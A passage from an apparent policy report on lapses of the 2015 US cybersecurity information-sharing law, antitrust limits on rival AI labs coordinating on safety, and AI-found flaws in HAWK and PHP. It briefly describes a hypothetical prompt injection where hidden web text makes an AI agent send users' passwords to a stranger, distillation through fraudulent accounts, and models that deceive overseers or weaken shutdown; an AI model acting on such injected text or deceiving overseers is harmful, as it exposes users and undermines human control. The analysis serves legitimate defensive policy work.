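Adding a clause to the Act would not be enough to cover findings about biological risks or deceptive models, because the whole Act is built around protecting information systems. CISA's automated system would also share these findings too widely, since it passes indicators to seven federal departments and offices and, after some cleaning, to every participating company. That works well for the address of a malicious server, but a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen would be dangerous to share this way. A separate law with a short list of recipients would make more sense.

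New definitions could also affect private agreements. In AEI's *Will Congress Allow One of the Nation's Critical Cybersecurity Laws to Lapse*, Cristin Flynn Goodwin notes a trend of using the Act's definitions in cybersecurity contracts written since 2015. If Congress changes those definitions, a contract that refers to the Act "as amended" may start to cover distillation attacks, while one that copied the old wording will not. Two labs that share information under different contracts could then have different confidentiality duties for the same report.

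## Lapses and short renewals of the 2015 Act and their effect on AI labs

The Act protects nobody while it is expired, and since September 2025 companies have never been able to count on it for more than about eight months ahead. The Act was originally set to last almost ten years, until September 30, 2025. Congress has since renewed it three times and let it lapse twice. The current renewal ends on December 11, 2026.

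### Three renewals and two gaps

Every renewal so far has been part of a government funding law. The November 2025 law reopened federal agencies after a shutdown (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). The February 2026 law changed nothing in the Act except its end date (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*). Congress acted earlier on the next renewal. The Senate passed a stopgap bill on August 8, 2026, the House passed it on September 1 by 370 votes to 48 (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*), and President Trump signed it. The bill moved the Act's end date to December 11, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

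| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The original term ends | The Act lapses for six weeks |
| November 12, 2025 | A funding law renews the Act | In force until January 30, 2026 |
| January 30, 2026 | That renewal ends | The Act lapses over a weekend and the Monday after it |
| February 3, 2026 | A second funding law renews the Act | In force until September 30, 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding law renews the Act before it can lapse | In force until December 11, 2026 |
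| December 11, 2026 | The current sunset | The Act lapses on December 12 unless Congress renews it |

Funding the government does not automatically renew the Act. The November 2025 law has a separate section that replaces the Act's end date with the date the temporary funding runs out. A funding law without such a section could keep every agency open and still let the Act lapse.

On December 8, three days before the sunset, lawmakers still disagreed about how to fund agencies past that Friday (Morgan, 2026, *As government shutdown approaches, Congress is split over how to keep federal*). Senate leaders wanted one large package that would run into early 2027 and might include the annual defense bill, while House leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). The White House had reportedly suggested funding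 the government through March 31, and some Democrats wanted a date in February (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

A separate funding bill would most likely give the Act a fourth short renewal. The Senate's package could bring a ten-year renewal, but only if the final defense bill includes it.

### The deadlock in the Senate

Few people in Congress object to the Act itself. The main obstacle to a long renewal is Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the Act. Paul told Roll Call that he would support a long renewal if Congress adopted his amendment on free speech, which he has had "for over two years". The amendment would make it illegal for the government to try to restrict speech, and Paul gave the example of sending the FBI to threaten a social media company.

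Paul's complaint is about the agency CISA, which contacted social media platforms during the Biden administration about posts on COVID-19 and the 2020 election. The Biden administration denied that this work limited free speech and said it had ended, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Senator Gary Peters of Michigan, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses Paul of confusing the agency with the Act.

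Peters is right that the two are different. A post claiming that an election was stolen is not a cyber threat indicator, so the Act doesn't protect a platform that shares it. But Paul can use a bill that so many people want as leverage to pass something else, whether or not the Act itself has faults. He also distrusts the agency that receives most reports under the Act.

Lawmakers have put forward four long renewals:

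| Proposal | Renewed through | Other changes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters's plain renewal | Fiscal year 2035 | None | Stalled in the Senate |
| Peters's bill from the autumn 2025 shutdown | Fiscal year 2035 | Protects sharing during the lapse; gives the Act a new name | Stalled in the Senate |
| House Homeland Security Committee bill | 2035 | Selected changes, including a definition of AI, and a new name | Passed committee unanimously in 2025; no floor vote by October 2026 |
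| House version of the defense bill | Ten years | None to the sharing rules that Starks reports | The Senate's version has no such extension |

A committee chair largely controls which bills the committee considers. In 2025 Paul canceled a session where Peters expected a renewal to come up. Party leaders can bypass a chair by adding a measure to a larger bill, which is how the short renewals passed. The defense bill is an obvious choice for a long renewal because Congress has passed it every year for decades, but Starks reports that Paul has objected to earlier attempts to use it.

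Paul is also opposing his own party's administration. Nextgov's *Trump admin will push for ‘long-term’ reauthorization of key cyber data-sharing law* (2026) reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, supported a long renewal in May 2026. He described it as part of an effort to share information quickly "in both directions" between companies and the government.

The committee's leadership may change when a new Congress meets in January 2027. Peters is retiring, and Paul could move to another committee. Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, the next most senior Democrat, cosponsored Peters's plain renewal. A new chair could end the deadlock within weeks, but that would not help anyone deciding on December 12 what to share.

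### Gold Eagle and reports to the government

A lapse would affect labs most directly when they report to the government. A White House order of June 2, 2026 called for a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports, and the government launched it as Gold Eagle. According to Faegre Drinker, the service sorts reports and forwards them to CERT/CC.

AI has made this service more useful because labs with similar models will find many of the same bugs, and volunteers who maintain small programs have little time to read duplicate reports.

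A report through this route involves CISA, CERT/CC, the product's maker, and the lab or researcher who found the flaw. It would normally describe the flaw, list the affected versions, and perhaps include a short program that demonstrates the attack. If someone is already exploiting the flaw, the lab may also want to send evidence of who is doing it and how.

CISA and CERT/CC can receive emailed reports without the 2015 Act. The Congressional Research Service thinks a lapse may not affect the technical side of CISA's older automated sharing system, because the Department of Homeland Security had begun building it under other legal powers. Gold Eagle would probably keep running too, but a lab using Gold Eagle during a lapse would lose the Act's immunity from lawsuits, limits on regulators and exemption from public-records requests.

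Suppose a lab tells CISA about an unpatched flaw in a water company's control software, and a journalist requests the report. With the Act in force, CISA could refuse the request under the Act's exemption. During a lapse, CISA could still refuse if it showed that the report was confidential business information. The lab could also submit the report through the separate federal program for critical infrastructure information, which doesn't expire with the Act. That program would cover the flaw in the water company's software, but not one in a photo-editing app.

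How much a lab needs the Act depends on what it shares. Most of the findings Anthropic has counted publicly went to open-source maintainers. No general law forbids telling programmers about bugs in their own code, so Anthropic could have sent nearly all of those reports without the Act.

If a lab catches someone using its model to break into banks, it may want to give CISA the user's prompts and account details. Federal privacy law limits when some online services may disclose their customers' messages, but how far those limits apply to chatbots is unsettled. The Act lets a lab share cyber threat indicators despite such laws. Without it, the lab's lawyers would have to decide whether an exception in the privacy law covers the disclosure, possibly while the attack is under way.

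### Reports sent before and during a lapse

Reports that a company sent before a lapse keep their protection. The Act's sunset clause, printed in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, keeps the Act in effect for authorized actions taken before the end date and for information obtained through them. For example, if a lab told CISA about a flaw in August 2025, the lapse in October did not give anyone a new right to sue over that report.

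The clause is less clear about what recipients may do after the lapse. Suppose a software maker received a lab's report in September 2025 and forwarded it to customers in October. The maker could argue that the Act still applied to the report, because the clause covers "information obtained" before the lapse. A plaintiff would reply that forwarding the report was a new action, taken after the Act's permission had lapsed. The wording favors the maker, but a cautious lawyer might still advise it to wait.

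A report first sent during a lapse has no protection at the time. The risk of a lawsuit outlasts the lapse, because a plaintiff often has two or three years to sue under state law. Congress can remove this risk by making a renewal retroactive, and it probably did so for the autumn 2025 lapse, although the wording of the November law leaves some room for argument.

*Public Law 119-37* (2025) renewed the Act in November by changing its end date, but did not mention the six-week lapse. A general section treats the period covered by the law as having begun on October 1. A plaintiff could argue that this section applies only to spending, the subject of most of the law. But Congress expressly stated that another of the law's extensions, of a charge on people convicted of certain crimes, was not retroactive "notwithstanding" the general section. It would hardly have needed to do that if the general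 section affected only spending. The plaintiff's best answer is that Congress explicitly backdated a section on old Space Shuttle contracts to September 30, 2025, but did not do so for the Act.

The February 2026 law makes the case for retroactive protection much stronger. After that law, the Act's text described one continuous period from December 18, 2015 to September 30, 2026, as Lexaris' *6 USC 1510* shows. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, from the law firm Wiley Rein, also treats the Act as renewed retroactively from its original expiration.

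In October 2025, a lawyer had to advise clients without knowing whether Congress would renew the Act or how it would word the renewal. Peters's shutdown bill would have explicitly provided retroactive protection, but it hadn't passed. Even a retroactive law can't undo everything that happens during a lapse. If an agency has already released a lab's report to a journalist, restoring the exemption from public-records requests doesn't make the report confidential again.

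### A 90-day disclosure that begins on November 1

Suppose a lab's model finds a flaw in a program that hospitals use to schedule operations. The lab reports it to the maker on November 1, 2026 and plans to publish after 90 days, on January 30, 2027. The first 40 of those days fall before the Act's sunset and the other 50 after it. The table assumes that Congress does not renew the Act during that time.

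| Day | What happens | Does the Act protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (November 1) | The lab reports the flaw to the maker | Yes, and the protection continues after the sunset |
| 19 (November 20) | The lab emails the same report to CISA | Yes, and the protection continues |
| 40 (December 11) | The Act reaches its sunset | Last day for new protected sharing |
| 45 (December 16) | The lab catches a user attacking hospitals through the flaw and sends the maker the user's prompts | No, unless a later renewal is retroactive |
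| 72 (January 12) | The maker forwards the lab's first report to hospitals | Arguably |
| 90 (January 30) | The lab publishes the flaw | No, and the Act may not have covered publication anyway |

The sunset does little to disrupt the routine part of this disclosure, because the lab sent its main reports in November. It causes trouble on day 45, when the lab has something new and urgent to share. The prompts might include a hospital employee's name or show that the user is a paying business customer with the means to sue. The lab could send only a description of the attack, which would reduce its risk of being sued but be less useful to the maker.

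It could also have asked the maker in November for a written promise not to sue over anything shared during the disclosure. That would be sensible even with the Act in force, but the promise wouldn't stop the user or the hospital employee from suing.

Any 90-day disclosure that started after September 12 runs past the December sunset. If Congress renewed the Act through March 31, a 90-day disclosure would fit into the new period only if a lab started it before the end of December. The shorter deadlines that Anthropic will use from January 2027 would help. A 30-day disclosure begun on November 1 would have ended on December 1, ten days before the sunset, but a 45-day one would have run five days past it.

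### Effects while the Act is in force

Short renewals can also discourage sharing while the Act is in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) advised companies during the first lapse to examine their sharing arrangements immediately and see which could continue. After the November renewal, the law firm told them to prepare for another lapse. A company that followed this advice would have paid for a legal review in October 2025 and might have wanted another before each new deadline. Later reviews should cost less because some of the work carries over, but a lawyer still has to check what Congress changed.

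In *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine welcomed the February renewal but warned that repeated short renewals and lapses make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the Act or plan around it.

Planning matters most for automated sharing. To join CISA's automated system, a company signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its security equipment. A lab whose models find hundreds of flaws a week would have good reason to build something similar for its reports. But if the work would take four months and the Act is guaranteed for only ten more weeks, the lab's managers may have an employee email the reports instead.

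Managers may still build the system if they expect Congress to renew the Act again, as it has every time so far. The lab would also need most of the same equipment to report flaws directly to software makers, whether or not the Act was in force. Uncertainty about renewal should therefore matter more for a system built solely to send customer data to the government than for one that sends bug reports to software makers.

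### Predictions, opinions and measurements

Most of the published evidence is prediction. In October 2025, Mayer Brown (2025) wrote that sharing "may be chilled" without the Act's protections. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service warned that if the Act expired, companies might become less willing to share, and the market for selling cybersecurity services to other companies "may collapse". No such collapse happened during the six-week lapse in 2025, but many companies probably expected Congress to restore the Act, so the lapse isn't a fair test of a permanent expiry.

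On November 1, 2026, 35 business associations, led by the Business Roundtable and including the Chamber of Commerce, asked Congress to put the ten-year renewal in the final defense bill. Starks reports that they argued AI systems can now find and exploit flaws "at machine speed", so defenders have to share information faster, and that how quickly they can do so depends on the legal certainty the Act provides.

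The first half of this argument is sound, and Anthropic gave much the same reason for shortening its disclosure deadlines. The second half needs evidence that legal doubt is what slows defenders down. If a software maker takes 60 days to write a patch, renewing the Act will not shorten that time.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, published a report on AI and cybersecurity in November 2026. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), the experts the office consulted wanted a long-term renewal of the 2015 Act. The article criticizes the report for never mentioning the two lapses. The experts' opinion is a reason to take the concern seriously, but it doesn't measure the lapses' effects.

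People who watched sharing during the lapses offer somewhat better evidence. CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026) concludes that sharing slowed in 2025 but did not collapse. In its account, the chief security officer of Health-ISAC, through which health care organizations exchange threat information, reported that companies had become less willing to share with the government. Others, including a senior director at the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, reported involving lawyers more often before sharing. However, CNAS gives no figures, and trade groups have an interest in the renewal.

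The Health-ISAC officer also noticed less information coming from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. But the government was shut down for the same six weeks as the lapse, and agencies with many of their staff at home would have sent out fewer warnings even if the Act had been in force. The second lapse doesn't help separate the effect of losing the Act from the effect of the shutdown, because it lasted only about three days, including a weekend.

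Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance and wants Congress to renew the Act, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long renewal. His account is the most useful because this part of it goes against his interest. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share, or from sharing more. He also noticed fewer alerts from CISA over the past year, but he blamed staff and funding cuts.

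Daniel's distinction makes sense. An established member of a sharing group already has the contracts, software and trusted colleagues to keep sharing through a short gap with little extra effort. A newcomer first has to persuade its lawyers and pay for the equipment. But Daniel has a better view of his own members than of companies that never applied, so his remark about newcomers is closer to an informed guess.

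Few measurements of sharing exist. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that use of CISA's automated sharing system fell steeply between 2020 and 2022. The risk of a lapse did not cause that decline, because the Act still had years to run. Congress's handling of the Act therefore can't explain the whole difference between 2020 and 2025. The figures are also a poor measure of companies' willingness to share, because most of the indicators in the system come from government agencies.

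It is also hard to measure how much the Act helped when it wasn't at risk of lapsing. Wiley Rein credits it with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecommunications companies. The firm quotes an FBI official who praised those companies for inviting in FBI technical teams. But going straight to the FBI doesn't ordinarily give a company the Act's immunity from lawsuits, so at least some of that cooperation may have happened for other reasons.

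### What this implies for AI labs

The evidence about AI labs is indirect, because none of these accounts of slower sharing comes from a lab and health care companies handle different information. Frontier labs resemble Daniel's newcomers in that they have only recently begun to find vulnerabilities in large numbers. According to CNAS, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. Labs are now deciding what to build for reporting such findings, while they cannot rely on the law staying in force.

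Anthropic's own figures suggest that the uncertainty hasn't stopped labs from reporting ordinary bugs. Anthropic had reported more than 5,000 findings by early November, in a year when the Act was never secure for more than eight months. The figures can't show how many more it would have reported under a ten-year renewal, but the number of people available to check findings and write patches seems much more likely to have limited reporting, because most of the reported findings still had no known fix.

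If short renewals are discouraging labs from sharing, they are more likely to affect evidence about attackers, customer records and other material that a company's lawyers would want to read first. Outsiders rarely learn when a lab decides not to send a report, but CISA could help by publishing how many reports it received from private companies in each week of 2025 and 2026. A drop during the autumn 2025 gap would be hard to interpret because of the shutdown. But if reports declined gradually as each sunset approached and recovered after each renewal, that would be good evidence that the deadlines themselves reduce sharing.

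### The case for an expiration date

An expiration date forces Congress to review the Act, which is useful because the Act takes away other people's right to sue and because the privacy objections raised in 2015 carry more weight now that a lab's evidence may be a chat log. A ten-year renewal without changes would keep the 2015 definitions until 2035, although Congress could amend them sooner.

CNAS agrees that laws like the 2015 Act need oversight but argues that the sunset hasn't provided it. It says that over ten years the sunset has produced uncertainty instead of reliable reform and has drawn attention away from the Act's substance. It recommends that Congress make the Act permanent, or at least renew it for much longer, and improve it through ordinary hearings and amendments. It notes that the 2022 law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents has no sunset.

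The record supports CNAS on the result, since Congress has changed only the expiration date in three renewals. But the sunset did prompt new proposals. The House committee's bill would add a definition of AI, and the committee probably would not have reopened a permanent law in 2025 to do so. The more serious problem is that the deadline gives the most power to whoever is willing to let the Act lapse. Paul has used that power to seek a rule about social media, which has little to do with whether companies should have immunity for sharing malware.

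The Congressional Research Service reports that recent inspector-general reviews found no personal information shared in violation of the Act. This gives some reassurance about a longer renewal, but it can't show how the Act would work if labs began sending thousands of chat transcripts.

Daniel's proposal for a medium-term renewal seems the best compromise. Three or four years would be long enough for a lab to build a reporting system and for Congress to see what labs send. A spring sunset would also separate the Act from the unrelated funding fights in autumn.

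Congress could also reduce the harm from a missed deadline. CNAS mentions that under Section 702, the foreign surveillance law, certifications already in place may continue during a lapse, though the government can't seek new ones. A similar rule for the 2015 Act could let companies that were already sharing continue for a year after the sunset. The lab in the hospital example could then send the attacker's prompts on day 45 with the same protection it had on day 1. Companies that hadn't yet started sharing would still have to wait for Congress, so the rule would help least the organizations that Daniel thinks the uncertainty has discouraged.

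## Sharing between rival labs and antitrust law

AI labs that warn each other about flaws are usually competitors, and antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes. It shares civil enforcement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and customers harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

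### Sharing a flaw and holding back a model

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal per se, which means the companies can't defend them by pointing to good results. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

Exchanging information is not illegal in itself, but it can be evidence of an agreement or make one easier to keep. If two labs tell each other their launch dates, both may stop hurrying without making a formal deal. A warning about a prompt that makes both labs' chatbots leak files carries much less risk because it reveals nothing about prices or plans, and each lab can still decide what to release and when.

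An agreement to hold back a model keeps it from customers, and Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* warns that such an agreement could resemble a limit on output and so be illegal per se. Safety may not be a good defense even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had forbidden engineers to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. Labs that want to slow down together because racing makes them careless would be making a similar argument.

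Rival labs would do better to argue that their agreement helps competition, for example because a shared safety test lets customers trust and compare their products. That argument is fairly strong for a test that each lab can pass whenever it is ready, but weak for an agreement not to launch before a set date.

A lawsuit is already testing how far rival labs can go in coordinating publicly. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued the companies (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). They allege that the companies agreed to a slowdown that makes paid subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers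 nationwide. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for an exemption.

The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed to something. Four executives praising the same idea on the same day is some evidence of an agreement, but they could all have meant it as a request to the government. Even a weak case can make a lab's lawyers more cautious about meeting with rivals.

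### The 2014 statement and the 2015 exemption

The Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies were also reluctant to share ordinary cybersecurity information because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. In April 2014 the agencies issued a joint policy statement to reassure them. They wrote that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing", because the information is typically technical and very different from prices or business plans.

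The 2014 statement still appears to be in force. Just Security's August 2026 article recommends it as a model for AI guidance and mentions no withdrawal. But in late 2024 the agencies withdrew their broader guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, which the 2014 statement had cited. The statement's reasoning about technical information doesn't depend on those guidelines, but lawyers now have less to cite for anything the statement doesn't cover. The statement also describes only how two federal agencies intend to enforce the law, so it doesn't stop a customer or a state from suing.

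The 2015 Act offers firmer protection. Under it, private entities do not violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators (the technical information about threats and vulnerabilities that the Act covers) or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose. The exemption also applies when they help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. It covers state antitrust law too, to the extent that law is consistent with federal law.

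A separate clause lists what the Act does not permit:

- price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolizing and boycotts
- exchanging price or cost information
- exchanging customer lists
- exchanging information about "future competitive planning"

A release date is plainly part of competitive planning, so the exemption covers discussion of the flaw but not of the launch. The ban on sharing customer lists could also cause trouble for a lab that wants to send its rivals the names of suspicious accounts. A court would probably distinguish a list of fake accounts from a list of customers to poach, but a list that mixed the two would be risky.

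The exemption lapses with the rest of the Act, but the 2014 statement has no expiration date. Labs that share an ordinary vulnerability during a lapse would therefore still have a good argument that the sharing is lawful, though they would have to make it under the rule of reason.

### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

The big labs share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of frontier models. Neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up belongs to the Forum, so a company outside it can release a widely used model and never hear about an attack that members have discussed.

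The members have been cautious about distillation, the copying of a model through its outputs. According to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. A lab that blocks such accounts may only drive the attackers to a competitor, so the labs would benefit from comparing internet addresses, patterns of use and hashed prompts, which are codes that let two labs check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the text. Just Security quotes the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testifying that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all.

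Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from an exemption, and Just Security's two writers helped the sponsors of a bill that would create one. But the labs have been asking for clearer rules for some time. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's request that regulators explain what safety coordination current law allows. Just Security's writers concede that competition and personal rivalries may also keep the labs from cooperating. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves the labs more room to coordinate than the debate suggests.

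### What the Latta amendment would allow

In June 2026 Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, filed an amendment to the House defense bill that would have gone well beyond the 2015 exemption. Latta (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, defines a "covered artificial intelligence security risk" as the potential for AI to do any of the following:

- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
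- disrupt critical infrastructure badly enough to affect national security, the economy or public health
- substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, control or shut down the AI
- improve itself, or substantially help AI improve itself, in a way that creates a reasonable risk of one of those harms
- be stolen, weaponized or developed by a "covered nation" (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran) in a way that significantly threatens national security
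- be open to unauthorized access, copying, distillation or tampering, if this creates a substantial risk of one of the first four items or benefits a covered nation

The definition covers several findings that the 2015 Act leaves out, though neither covers bias. Under the definition, labs could tell each other that a model helps novices grow a virus, or that it deceives its overseers, if the deception substantially weakens the overseers' control. But the definition probably wouldn't cover a vulnerability that exposes a few customers' files, which the 2015 Act does cover.

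Labs could exchange information or "assistance", which includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one lab could lend another its testers for a week. The labs would have to act in good faith and "exclusively" for a security purpose, though the amendment defines "exclusively" to allow an insubstantial amount of other use. A lab that received help would also need reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. For example, it might keep a rival's test results on a server that its product managers can't open.

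The amendment would also let labs agree to delay or limit the release, development, training or testing of AI to reduce one of the listed risks. They would first have to notify the Attorney General and the FTC in writing, describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. They could then begin the restriction immediately, without approval, and the text sets no limit on how long it could last.

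There are reasonable arguments for such a provision. Just Security points out that if several labs have comparable models, a foreign company can distill whichever one is easiest to reach, so restricting early access works only if all the labs do it. Labs may also want to give the government more than the 30 days of voluntary review that a 2026 executive order requested, but each may fear falling behind the others if it does so alone.

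The safeguards are uneven, however. The amendment states that its sharing provision doesn't permit price-fixing, dividing markets or boycotts, but it includes no such statement for delays. It also exempts the notices from public-records requests, so customers might never learn why a product was late. And it omits the 2015 Act's ban on exchanging "future competitive planning", presumably because labs can hardly coordinate a delay without discussing their plans.

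The exemption is an affirmative defense, so a lab that is sued would have to prove its good faith and its purpose by a preponderance of the evidence. It might win only after handing over years of internal emails. The government could also ask a court to stop the cooperation if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that the labs were acting in bad faith or were unreasonably anticompetitive. Another clause denies any exemption after such a determination. Read literally, it would let either agency remove the labs' defense against private suits too, perhaps even for a delay they had already carried out. This clause might limit how much the exemption reassures labs.

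### What became of the amendment

It is unclear what the House did with Latta's amendment, but its sponsors soon turned to a separate bill. On July 14 Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's defense bill over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). Nine days later, Latta and three other members of Congress introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It keeps the amendment's list of risks, protection for coordinated delays and affirmative defense. It would also let a court stop cooperation that a lab had entered in good faith, if that cooperation was reasonably likely to make the danger worse.

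Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured their own narrow AI antitrust exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year. An exemption could still become law as part of the final bill.

The politics became harder after Amodei published an essay asking the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the labs didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had already said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to one.

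FTC chair Andrew Ferguson objected to calls for AI antitrust exemptions on September 15 at an event at Georgetown University. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Ferguson said that when companies ask for "a host of regulations and an antitrust exemption" together, "all of my alarm bells go off". He thought the regulations would protect established companies from new competitors, and that also asking for an exemption made the request more suspicious.

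Ferguson has a point about delays. If the largest labs helped write costly safety rules and then agreed on how fast to release models, start-ups would struggle to meet the rules, and customers would have fewer rivals to turn to while the labs waited. His objection is much weaker against sharing a vulnerability, which doesn't keep anyone out of the market, particularly if start-ups receive the warning too. His doubts also matter in practice because the FTC is one of the two agencies that could have challenged a delay under Latta's text.

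When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust specialists about agreements to slow down AI development, most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. Just Security objects that the letters often take months, and that neither letters nor guidance would bind private plaintiffs.

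Agency guidance would probably be enough for sharing, where the legal risk is already low and the obstacle is lawyers' caution. It would help much less with a joint delay, because subscribers could sue regardless of the agencies' views. A law requiring each lab to wait would avoid this problem, because the labs would be obeying a rule instead of making an agreement. It would also bind labs that didn't want to join.

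### Three labs and one attack

Suppose in November 2026 a lab called Alder discovers that invisible text on a web page can make its AI agent send a user's passwords to a stranger. The same text works on the agents of two rivals, Birch and Cedar. The table compares the exemption in the 2015 Act with what Latta's amendment would have allowed if Congress had enacted it.

| What the labs do | 2015 Act | Latta amendment |
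|---|---|---|
| Alder sends its rivals the text and explains how it works | Protected | Protected only if the attack could lead to one of the listed harms or benefits a covered nation |
| Engineers from all three labs build a filter together | Protected | Same condition |
| They agree to keep the attack secret until all three have the filter | Probably protected | Probably protected, on the same condition |
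| Birch mentions the price and launch date of its next agent | Not protected | Price not protected; date perhaps, as part of planning a permitted delay |
| All three agree not to launch new agents before March 31 | Not protected | Protected if they notify both agencies first and can prove their purpose |

Under current law, protection stops when Birch brings up its launch. The earlier exchanges remain protected, but a plaintiff could use Birch's remark as evidence that the labs were coordinating on more than a repair. Cedar's engineers should say that they can't discuss the launch, leave the call if Birch continues, and tell their lawyers.

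Each lab may still postpone its own launch without an exemption if it decides alone. But if Alder decides that afternoon that its agent isn't safe to release, and Birch and Cedar announce the same delay the next morning, a court may wonder whether the three decided separately. Alder's position would be much stronger if it had written down its own reasons before the call, and if nobody on the call had known when the other labs planned to launch.

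## AI-found flaws in PHP, HAWK and encryption

Alder, Birch and Cedar could fix their problem with a filter and a few calls. Three real disclosures in 2026 raised harder questions about when to tell the public and whether the government can prevent publication. In each case, researchers used AI to study published algorithms or open-source code. They could do this on their own computers, which creates little risk under anti-hacking law, so the legal questions mostly concern how they shared their findings, when they published, and what tools they released.

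### HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check who sent a file and whether anyone has altered it. An international team designed it to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) names Leo Ducas as one of the designers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review.

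On July 28, 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack on HAWK found with Claude Mythos Preview. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength in bits. Each lost bit halves an attacker's work, so the total work falls by far more than half. The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026) reports that the model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, while people mainly managed the project and verified the computations. According to PostQuantum.com, HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

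Anthropic faced few legal obstacles to studying HAWK and publishing its attack. NIST, the standards agency, requires the owners of a candidate's sample code to let anyone copy and modify it for the public review, so Anthropic had permission to study it. No product used HAWK, so no customer could complain that publication had exposed them. The designers might have had a grievance if the attack had been wrong, but their withdrawal makes it hard to argue that it was.

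Publishing immediately also made sense because a delay is meant to protect users while a vendor writes a patch, but HAWK had no users. The purpose of NIST's review is to find weaknesses, and according to The Quantum Insider, researchers broke an earlier candidate in about an hour on a laptop.

Anthropic also published an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. A cryptography blog post, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), called the two results "very different in quality". Neither result affected a system in use, so neither needed a period of secrecy.

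### PHP

An estimated 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP, so its maintainers had much less room for error. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP and reported two critical flaws, according to The Next Web. The threat feed OffSeq says the flaws let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. News of the flaws leaked before the maintainers were ready, and on October 21 they released emergency fixes, including for old versions that no longer received routine support.

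Many people feared that attackers with AI would work faster than the people installing the fixes. TechTarget reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, SC Media UK knew of successful attacks only on a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers. OffSeq also lists real victims, including devices made by the security company Palo Alto Networks, and dates the first attempted attacks to shortly before the fixes came out. OffSeq is a threat feed, so it is not strong evidence of how much damage was done, but the timing suggests that the leak mattered.

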